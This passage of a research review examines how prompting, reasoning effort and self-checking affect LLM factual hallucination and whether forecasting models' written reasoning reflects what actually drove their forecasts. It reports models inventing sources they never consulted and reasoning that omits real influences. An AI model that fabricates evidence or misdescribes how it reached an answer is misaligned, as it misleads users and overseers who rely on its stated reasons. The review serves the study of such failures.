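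One TriviaQA question asks for Walter Matthau's first film. With the subproblem prompt, a model gave a wrong answer and attributed it to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Over repeated attempts, the model still gave the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, 3 times out of 15 for EigenScore and once out of 20 for SelfCheckGPT. This disagreement among answers is a useful warning, but finding it requires generating 15 or 20 of them.

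### What solved examples add

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested examples without reasoning on GPT-4o mini. On a fact-checking test, the model's accuracy was 80.5% with no examples and between 81.5% and 86.5% with 100 to 300. Five examples chosen for their similarity to each question did as well as a fixed list of 200. The largest gain was only 12 more correct answers out of 200, and they didn't test whether it was significant. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, examples lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points. Neither test measured abstention or the invention of details in longer answers.

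Examples had less effect in *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026), which tested five small models on 962 questions about hospital discharge notes. The prompts included a good answer, a corrected mistake, or one of each, taken from the most similar case available. They brought little or no improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. Step-by-step prompts helped only some models. Since the notes contain the answers, this experiment tests faithfulness to a document rather than recall.

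Examples can also control how much a model writes. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had models write short biographies. With three example biographies in the prompt, Llama 65B averaged 16.6 facts per biography, and a checking program found support for 55.9% of them. With no examples, Llama 2 70B Chat averaged 64.9 facts, and 41.3% had support. Cutting the chat model's biographies to ten sentences raised the supported share only to 42.7%, so length explains very little of the gap. The models also differ, so the examples may not explain the gap either.

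Examples might be most useful for teaching a model when to abstain, but the closest evidence comes from studies of instructions and training. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain raised GPT-4o's abstentions from 0 to 100 on 100 questions that all called for abstention, while GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The test included no answerable questions, so it can't show how many correct answers such an instruction would prevent.

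*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) gives some idea of how many right answers a model loses by declining questions. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about facts it hadn't learned raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it attempted only 58.7% of all questions. Assuming the original model attempted every question, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of the total, and right answers fell from 43% to 36%.

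That training used questions the model was known to be unable to answer. A person writing three examples for a prompt usually doesn't know which facts the model has learned. If an example shows "I don't know" after a question the model could have answered, it may teach the model to abstain too often.

### Examples that include reasoning

Few-shot chain-of-thought had mixed results in an early test on questions about a supplied text. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, compared examples that gave only answers with examples that put an explanation before the answer. The explanations improved the strongest model, text-davinci-002, on all three tests, by 5 to 15 points. They helped the three weaker models on some tests and hurt them on others. For example, the accuracy of OPT, one of the weaker models, fell from 40.5% to 29.6%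 on simple puzzles about who knows whom.

The explanations were often false even though the facts were in the prompt. When InstructGPT explained its reasoning before answering the puzzles, 72.8% of its explanations matched the text. When it answered first and explained afterwards, 51.6% matched the text, but 95.2% supported the answer. Checking only whether the explanation supported the answer would have missed most of these false explanations.

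False explanations still helped identify wrong answers. With the answer-first prompt, Ye and Durrett considered up to five candidate answers and rejected any whose explanation didn't match the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The model wrote each explanation after its answer, so it couldn't affect the answer, and the gain came entirely from checking explanations against the text.

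Checking is harder when the facts come from the model's memory. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, warns that explanations from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts are unreliable for checking facts. Gekhman and colleagues instead used a model with web search to check the recalled facts. They estimated that keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

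No controlled test of factual hallucination seems to have compared all four combinations of examples and reasoning. Liao and colleagues tested examples and step-by-step reasoning separately but not together. Ye and Durrett tested examples with and without reasoning, but had no prompt without examples. We therefore don't know whether the two techniques add to each other's effects or one makes the other unnecessary.

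### Reasoning compared with checking

Chain-of-Verification, the method that Dhuliawala and colleagues developed, adds a specific kind of reasoning. One of their examples asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model writes a draft list, which includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It writes questions to check the draft, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers those questions, and gives Clinton's birthplace as Chicago.
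4. It writes a new list without Clinton.

This method was tested on 56 similar questions about people's professions and birthplaces. The table gives the average number of right and wrong names per list, and the share of names that were right.

| Model | Prompt | Right names | Wrong names | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Plain | 0.55 | 3.93 | 12% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Step by step | 0.75 | 8.92 | 8% |
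| Llama 65B | Solved examples | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Llama 65B | Examples with checks, all in one prompt | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Llama 65B | Examples with checks, answered without seeing the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |

The step-by-step prompt produced slightly more right names but more than twice as many wrong ones. Checking removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones. The two techniques were tested on different models, so the table can't show exactly how much better checking is, but each comparison within a model is fair.

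The one-prompt version is close to few-shot chain-of-thought, since its examples show the checks before the final answer. It raised the share of correct names from 17% to 29%, so examples with reasoning can reduce hallucination when the reasoning consists of checks. Hiding the draft while the model answers the checking questions raised the share to 36%. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that models tend to repeat mistakes from a draft they can see. They also found that open questions ("Where was Clinton born?") worked better than yes-or-no questions, possibly because the models tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

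Checking made the model's answers more accurate with little loss of correct information. On a set of general knowledge questions with several answers each, the share of the model's answers that were correct rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all correct answers that it found rose from 38% to 46%. In the biographies, a version that also compared each check with the draft raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%. That implies that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

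Liao and colleagues also had good results with checking. Each model looked for an error in its answer, rewrote the answer if it found one, and kept the new version unless it seemed worse. This significantly improved three of the five models, with the largest gain on a small DeepSeek model, from 76.9% to 85.9%. The rewriting prompt also included a solved example, so checking may not explain all of the improvement. BioMistral, a medical model, often couldn't follow the instruction to find its own mistakes and wrote unrelated medical facts instead.

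*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that Chain-of-Verification relies on the model's own knowledge, so it can confirm a wrong answer. For example, a model that had learned that Clinton was born in New York would repeat that error when it checked. In the biography test, a commercial system that searched the web was more accurate than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

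## When does longer reasoning add hallucinations?

Longer reasoning adds hallucinations mainly when it leads a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. It can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, although in a test that counted changes in both directions, it corrected more answers than it spoiled. Reasoning helps most when a model has learned the relevant facts but needs several steps to recall or combine them, or when it can search for new ones.

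### More effort, about the same accuracy

Test-time scaling means letting a model do more computation when it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without web search. SimpleQA has short questions with one answer. FACTS Parametric has questions that resemble what people type into a search engine (e.g. "highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES has questions that take several facts to answer (e.g. which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

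The researchers lengthened reasoning by raising each model's effort setting or token limit where it had one. For the Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they instead added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop thinking. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions under that instruction, so the researchers removed it from those two models' prompts. Another model graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted, and disagreed with human graders on only 2 of 300 responses.

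Longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at high effort as at low effort, with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

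The Gemini 2.5 models were an exception on accuracy, which rose by more than 6 points on SimpleQA as their token limit increased from 256 to 1,024. The lower limits had often stopped them before they finished reasoning. Raising the limit to 2,048 didn't help further.

### Willingness to answer

The hallucination rate that Zhao and colleagues use is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. It is the product of two quantities:

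$$h = a \times e$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the model attempts and $e$ is the share of those attempts that are wrong. A model can therefore hallucinate less just by attempting less. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | 50 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Longer, and more cautious | 30 | 35 | 35 | 53.8% |
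| Longer, and bolder | 32 | 62 | 6 | 66.0% |

The cautious model's hallucination rate falls from 50% to 35% while its accuracy stays at 30%. This is a real benefit, because the model has become better at declining questions it would get wrong. Declining 15 of its 80 attempts at random would have lost about six right answers. The bolder model attempts 14 more questions and gets two more right, but also makes 12 more false statements.

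Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that a model answered wrongly at one effort level but not at the other, and found that the model had usually abstained at the other level. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less at high effort, and 93.1% of the wrong answers that disappeared became abstentions rather than right answers. They don't explain why longer reasoning makes some models attempt more questions and others fewer.

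They also compared six models with thinking off and with thinking on at a low setting. These are the SimpleQA results, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Off | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 15.0% | 82.4% | 2.6% | 85% |
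| GPT-5 mini | On | 22.1% | 40.6% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 92% |
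| Qwen3 14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 91% |

Qwen3 8B behaved like the cautious model in the invented example. Its hallucination rate fell by 47 points while its accuracy hardly changed. Gemini's wrong answers rose by 19 points and its right answers by 10. For Gemini, Claude and both Qwen models, the share of attempts that were wrong changed by about 5 points or less, so most of the change in hallucination came from how many questions they attempted. (Claude's prompts also differed between the two modes.) The two GPT-5 models improved in a more useful way, because a much smaller share of their attempts were wrong.

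A little thinking helped GPT-5, but more thinking undid much of the benefit. Its wrong answers rose 9 percentage points between low and high effort, to about 24% of questions, the same as with thinking off.

A combined score can hide this kind of change. Zhao and colleagues report an F-score, $2c/(2c+2i+n)$, where $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of questions the model got right, got wrong and declined. Attempting one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5's score stayed around 52% at every effort level, so any guess with better than about a 26% chance of being right would raise it. Someone checking a drug dose would probably want the model to decline at those odds.

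### Inventing support for a first guess

A model's reasoning gives some idea of how it goes from declining a question to answering it. gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence association. The correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain, and declined to answer.

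At high effort, the model listed several years before settling on "maybe" 2005. Its reasoning then said that his CV might list the award under 2005, later that it had read an announcement, and finally that the association's website included him in that year's list. None of this was evidence, because the model had no access to these sources. It still ended "fairly sure" and answered 2005. Early on, its reasoning had also put the association's first fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer.

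Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked the size of a 2006 Florida bail bond, which was \$3,000. With a limit of 256 tokens, it ran out of tokens and declined to answer. With 512, it wrote that CNN and The New York Times both gave the figure as \$2 million, although it had no search tool.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on SimpleQA, they found that wrong final answers first appeared, on average, 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier at high effort, but this is true only relative to the length of the reasoning. If the reasoning is eight times as long, 17.2% of the way through is about three times as many tokens from the start. A better conclusion is that most of the extra reasoning comes after the wrong answer first appears, which gives the model many more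 chances to repeat and defend it.

More generally, wrong answers are more common when the reasoning contains false facts. On simple questions built from templates, Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts it recalled were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Question difficulty again explains part of the gap.

If longer reasoning adds hallucinations because each invented detail supports the next, separate attempts should reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having five models answer each question up to 15 times and taking the most common answer. Accuracy rarely improved, but hallucinations fell for all five models, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of the reduction again came from abstaining. If a model invents a different year on some attempts and abstains on others, "I don't know" can be the most common answer.

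### What thinking can't supply

There is also a mathematical reason why thinking alone has limits. Let $A$ be the right answer to question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response. Then

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't reveal more about the right answer than the trained model already contains, however long it thinks. If there are $m$ equally likely answers and the model holds $I$ bits of information about which is right, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives

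$$\Pr(\hat{R}\ne A) \ge 1-\frac{I+1}{\log_2 m}.$$

For a stranger's birthday, $m = 365$ and $I = 0$, so the model must fail on at least 88% of questions, counting a declined question as a failure. This bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time. If the model attempts 60% of the questions, it can get at most 12% of all the questions right, so it must answer at least 48% wrong.

The proof leaves open whether a model can immediately use everything it has learned, and thinking can help when it can't. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested whether models had stored a fact by giving them the Wikipedia text that leads up to it and asking for the next part. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they couldn't reliably answer questions about 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it. They had particular trouble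 when a question reversed the order of the original text, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played. Thinking improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

The leading models have usually learned well-documented facts, but small models often haven't learned obscure ones. This may be why thinking didn't help Qwen3 answer more SimpleQA questions correctly.

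Reasoning can help more on questions that combine several facts. On FRAMES, low-effort thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.6% to 64.9%, while wrong answers rose only from 10.4% to 15.4%. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the new birth year, reached the limit and wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

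Search removes the limit because it brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about obscure, hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucinations by more than 10 points.

### Right answers that thinking overturned

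Totals like these can't show whether thinking also turns right answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, checked this by running Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking off and then on. The 8B model was wrong both times on 36.08% of the questions, went from wrong to right on 11.74%, went from right to wrong on 7.50%, and was right both times on 44.68%.

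These are shares of all questions, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. The 8B model had 52.18% of questions right with thinking off, so thinking overturned 7.50/52.18, or 14.4%, of its right answers. It repaired 11.74/47.82, or 24.6%, of its wrong ones. The same calculation for every size gives:

| Qwen3 model | Right with thinking off | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers repaired | Net change in accuracy |
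|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.7% | 21.8% | 16.4% | +6.9 points |
| 4B | 39.8% | 14.7% | 20.2% | +6.3 points |
| 8B | 52.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% | +4.2 points |
| 14B | 59.1% | 11.4% | 25.6% | +3.7 points |
| 32B | 61.2% | 10.2% | 26.3% | +4.0 points |

Larger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones. Their net gain was smaller because they had fewer wrong answers to correct. If the 8B model did both at the same rates on other questions, thinking would lower its accuracy wherever it got more than about 63% right without thinking. The rates would probably change with difficulty, but this shows how thinking can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

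Wang and colleagues call the overturned answers "thinking-induced hallucination". The reasoning in these cases often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused". However, their scoring counts anything other than the right answer as wrong, so some of these cases may be abstentions. Some may also be due to chance. If a model's answers vary between runs, two runs with thinking off would also give different answers to some questions. Isolating the harm from thinking requires a comparison with that variation.

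### Working out what happens next

Forecasting requires working out consequences as well as recalling facts, so it matters whether thinking helps a model do that. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three settings where a program tracks the true state of the world: small simulated maps, chess positions, and records of commands typed into a Linux computer. Any answer that contradicts that state counts as a hallucination. "Perceptual" questions are about something in plain view, such as how many blue balls are in a room, while "causal" questions are about what an action or rule will lead to.

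On the maps, thinking lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, with causal errors rising from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading is enough to answer a perceptual question, but that reasoning through a causal question gives the model more chances to invent steps.

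The other results don't support a general rule that thinking harms causal reasoning. These are the causal error rates with thinking off and at medium effort:

| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 19.7% → 24.0% | 24.5% → 25.3% |
| Chess | 49.0% → 44.0% | 43.0% → 1.0% |
| Linux commands | 10.4% → 9.4% | 6.6% → 0.9% |

GPT-5.5 performed about the same on the maps at every effort level, but it improved greatly at chess with more effort. Sonnet's small changes on chess and Linux commands could be due to chance, but its causal errors on Linux commands fell to 4.7% with maximum thinking.

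On the maps, thinking slightly lowered both Claude models' average error on the six hardest causal levels, from about 30% to 28% for Sonnet and from 31% to 29% for Opus. The overall increase in error therefore seems to come from the three easier levels, where both models had apparently made very few errors without thinking. This looks more like the overturned answers in the Qwen test than a failure on problems that need a lot of foresight.

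Like forecasting, the causal questions require the model to start from a present state and follow its consequences forward. In one level, water advances one row of tiles per step, and the model has to predict which tiles will still be passable at a later step. In a chess question, it has to determine whether a particular move would leave a player in check.

They differ from most forecasts in nearly every other respect. Their rules are fixed and determine the answer, as in a word problem, whereas most forecasts involve missing information and people who can change their plans. The closest real forecasts are mechanical ones, such as when a reservoir will fill at its current rate. These results are therefore a reason to check the intermediate steps in a model's forecast, but they provide very little evidence of how effort affects a Brier score, which the tests on real events measure directly.

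### Things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any results that appeared in over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. The only correct response is to abstain, so anything else counts as a hallucination.

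The wording of the question strongly affected the hallucination rate. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated on only 4% of questions that asked whether an invented term existed, but on 73% of those that asked a "where" question about it, such as where it came from. "Where" questions imply that the thing is real, and the model usually accepted this.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones, and their two reasoning models did worse than most of the others. But the comparison can't show that reasoning was the cause, because it was between different models from different companies, not the same model with thinking on and off. One ordinary model, Gemma 3 12B, hallucinated on an average of 69% of questions about invented terms, compared with 45% for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

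The other comparison is more informative because it changes only the effort setting. When gpt-oss-20b went from low to medium effort, its average hallucination rate fell from 47% to 29% on invented terms and from 51% to 42% on invented names. The rate fell for every type of question. More reasoning evidently made the model more likely to identify a term as unfamiliar.

The true improvement could be smaller than it looks because, at medium effort, gpt-oss-20b often reached its token limit before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished answers. For example, if 70 of 100 attempts finished and 21 of those were hallucinations, the reported rate would be 30%. If the other 30 had also ended in hallucinations, the rate would have been 51%.

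### Why the results differ

Two models appear in experiments that seem to contradict each other. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, while Zhao and colleagues found that it makes the same model hallucinate more. Both can be true, because Gekhman and colleagues measured how often the model was right, not how often it declined to answer. In the table above, thinking led Gemini to attempt many more questions. About two-thirds of its attempts were wrong with or without thinking, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

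gpt-oss-20b hallucinated much more with extra effort on SimpleQA and less on invented terms. On SimpleQA, the question is about something real and the prompt invites the model to decline, so it often does so at low effort. More reasoning then produces candidate answers and reasons to believe one of them. On invented terms, the question itself encourages an answer, so the model often hallucinates at low effort and more reasoning can only help by raising doubts. (The SimpleQA comparison also went up to high effort, while the other stopped at medium.)

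Letting a model decline to answer may matter more than how much it reasons. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction to decline if unsure, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash got more than 70% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and Qwen3 8B got more than 90% wrong. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce these error rates. To reduce false statements, it is therefore probably better to add that instruction before increasing reasoning effort, but it needs testing first because it made two of the models decline nearly everything.

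Training probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes one team that found fewer hallucinations when developers trained a model on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. Models trained with only one of these stages tended to hallucinate more. Another team found that reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after training on examples.

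One possible reason is that developers mostly train models to reason about mathematics and code, where a chain of steps can lead to the answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concludes that by default they don't reason in the best way for recalling facts. The models didn't need the instruction for mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on factual questions improved models' recall.

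Wang and colleagues developed a training method to reduce the overturned answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question several times with thinking, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Their method adds attempts without thinking to the same group. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, half the attempts use thinking, and the model is right 80% of the time without thinking but only 50% with it. The average score is then 0.6 without thinking and 0 with it, so the group's average is 0.3. A right answer with thinking is 0.7 above that average and a wrong one is 1.3 below it. Since the two are equally common, training makes the model less likely to use thinking on questions like this. Wang and colleagues report that the method made two Qwen3 models more reliable on factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

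GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in these experiments, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently. To find out, researchers would need to test those models with and without permission to abstain, and report right, wrong and declined answers separately at each effort level.

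## Can the reasoning written beside a forecast be trusted?

The reasoning written beside a forecast can be trusted only partly. The evidence a model cites has often influenced its forecast, but the explanation can omit other influences. An explanation can also accurately report the reason for a forecast when that reason is false, for example because it comes from a fabricated news article. No published experiment seems to have tested whether solved examples or step-by-step prompts reduce false claims in forecasts. Giving the model real evidence usually improves its forecasts more than asking it to reason, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

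### What a model can invent

Suppose a model in the summer of 2024 gives a 40% probability that four Starship launches will reach outer space that year. Its explanation could contain at least five kinds of false statement. The examples here are made up.

| What the model invents | Example | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A past event | "A Starship reached space in January 2024." | Look for the launch in flight records |
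| A base rate | "SpaceX has met 70% of its yearly launch targets." | List the targets and count how many it met |
| A source | "A NASA report in May predicted two more launches." | Find the report and read the passage |
| A resolution rule | "Only launches that complete an orbit count." | Read the question's wording and rules |
| An account of how it reached the number | "I started at 70% and went down to 40% because of licensing delays." | Remove the news about licensing from the prompt and see whether the forecast rises |

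An auditor can check the events, rates, sources and rules cited in a forecast's reasoning against documents. Checking whether the reasoning shows how the model reached its number takes an experiment, because no document records that process. With Cao and colleagues' AuditForecast procedure, an auditor can also redo the arithmetic, but correct arithmetic doesn't prove that the listed factors were the ones that influenced the model.

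These errors come from three different problems. A model invents a fact when it states something false that none of its sources support. Its reasoning is unfaithful when it misdescribes what influenced the forecast, even if every fact in it is true. A model that accurately reports a fabricated article has relied on a false source but has not invented anything. A fact-checker would catch the fabricated article but could miss the unfaithful reasoning. A test of faithfulness could detect that reasoning and still miss the fabricated article.

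Some mistakes fall between these categories. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked models whether applications for "MATS" would open in March. Without news, one model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opened applications in March, and correctly answered yes. After reading news snippets, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show and wrongly answered no, even though everything it wrote about the show could have been true.

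Another question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A model answered no with 85% confidence, then switched to yes after reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%. It treated a possible increase almost as if it had already been decided.

### Removing the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues tested how much reasoning changes a forecast by comparing a model's answers with and without it. They used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that its developer had trained to forecast. The 302 questions called for short written answers, such as the name of the court that would hold a certain hearing, and most prompts included news articles. The model answered each question ten times with its usual reasoning and ten times without it. To prevent reasoning, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's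 output, so it had to answer immediately.

The model's immediate answer matched its usual answer on 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning (Spearman correlation 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. On two sets of questions from Al Jazeera news, which differed more from the training data, the answers matched 64% and 56% of the time, and reasoning helped even less.

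Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. Sarfati and colleagues repeatedly ran a smaller model from the same family with reasoning. Even at the least random setting, at most 66% of its attempts at a question gave its most common answer.

An explanation written after an early answer can still be true. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and then correctly list the signs that identify it. The model also had the articles as input before it answered, so its early answer could already reflect them. But the result is a good reason not to treat the written steps as a record of how the model reached its number. It is also consistent with the small effect of chain-of-thought prompts on Brier scores.

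The researchers then checked whether reasoning helped more when the model was uncertain at the start. They took its eight most probable immediate answers, scaled their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if one answer has all the probability, 0.69 if two answers are equally likely, and 2.08 if all eight are. The questions were divided into three equal groups by entropy.

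| Initial uncertainty | Right when answering immediately | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group. Their rounded figures don't support that, because the gain is 4 points in both the middle and the high group. Each group has only about 100 questions, so none of these differences is reliable. (The three gains also average about 3 points rather than 1.9, perhaps because the two analyses obtained the immediate answers in slightly different ways.)

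It is much clearer that reasoning did little to help on the questions the model was most uncertain about, since it still got 87% of them wrong. Across all the questions where the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. The right answer was usually not among the model's initial candidates. If neither the articles nor the model's training indicates which court will hold a hearing, longer reasoning can't supply it.

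Accuracy depended heavily on the articles. The smaller model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article mentioned the correct answer, but on only 26% to 33% when none did. Part of that gap probably exists because outcomes that newspapers already discuss are easier to predict.

However, missing answers in the articles explain only a little of the difference in accuracy between the uncertainty groups. The articles contained the right answer for 16% of the low-uncertainty questions and 5% of the high-uncertainty ones. Even if having the answer in the articles raised accuracy by 60 points, that would account for only about 7 of the 43 points between the two groups. The rest may come from other useful evidence, or from some questions being harder.

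Sarfati and colleagues suggest using the model's initial uncertainty to decide what it does next. It would answer immediately when fairly certain, reason when moderately uncertain, and search for more evidence when very uncertain. They found that skipping the reasoning on suitable questions saved 30% to 47% of generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. They didn't test the search step.

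### Changing the evidence

The same researchers tested the faithfulness of the 8B model's written reasoning by changing the articles in the prompt and checking whether the reasoning changed with the forecast.

The first test removed one real article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions and averaged the model's stated probability over three attempts. The average moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 comparisons. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning showed no change, meaning that the texts written with and without the article differed no more than texts from repeated attempts at the original prompt. Across all comparisons, larger changes in the forecast were only weakly associated with larger changes in the reasoning (Spearman correlation 0.22).

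This is some evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but the 23% is a rough figure. The researchers measured differences by comparing words and sequences of characters, so changing "likely" to "unlikely" would hardly register. Chance may also explain some of the movement in the forecasts. If the stated probability varies between attempts with a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of three attempts has a standard deviation of

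$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.82\,s.$$

With $s$ at about 6.6 percentage points, chance alone would move 35% of the comparisons by more than 5 points, the same share that was observed. The true variation may be smaller, but more attempts per prompt would have made the result much more convincing.

In the second test, the researchers added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, to the prompt for each of 489 questions.

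| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning didn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast followed the article | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast didn't follow it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model usually followed the fabricated article and cited it. Its reasoning was mostly faithful in this test, but the forecast still depended on false information. The model followed the article without mentioning it slightly more often than the table suggests, because a question counted as a mention if any of its three attempts cited the article. Of the individual attempts that followed the article, 3.8% didn't mention it.

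The two tests probably gave different results because a dramatic fake report is easy to notice and cite, while one of several ordinary articles can shift a forecast slightly without standing out. Readers can therefore trust the reasons a model gives more than they can trust that it has listed them all.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to detect hidden influences with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. Across both tests, changes in the probe's estimate tracked changes in the forecast fairly closely (correlation 0.57). The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and 79% of the time in the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change. This doesn't rule out chance as the explanation, since the probe might also register random differences between attempts.

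The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated about 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. But the probe and the stated confidence were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a simple correction to the stated numbers might have worked about as well. That would also be more practical for most users, who can't inspect the internal activity of commercial models.

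### Fabricated articles and the strongest models

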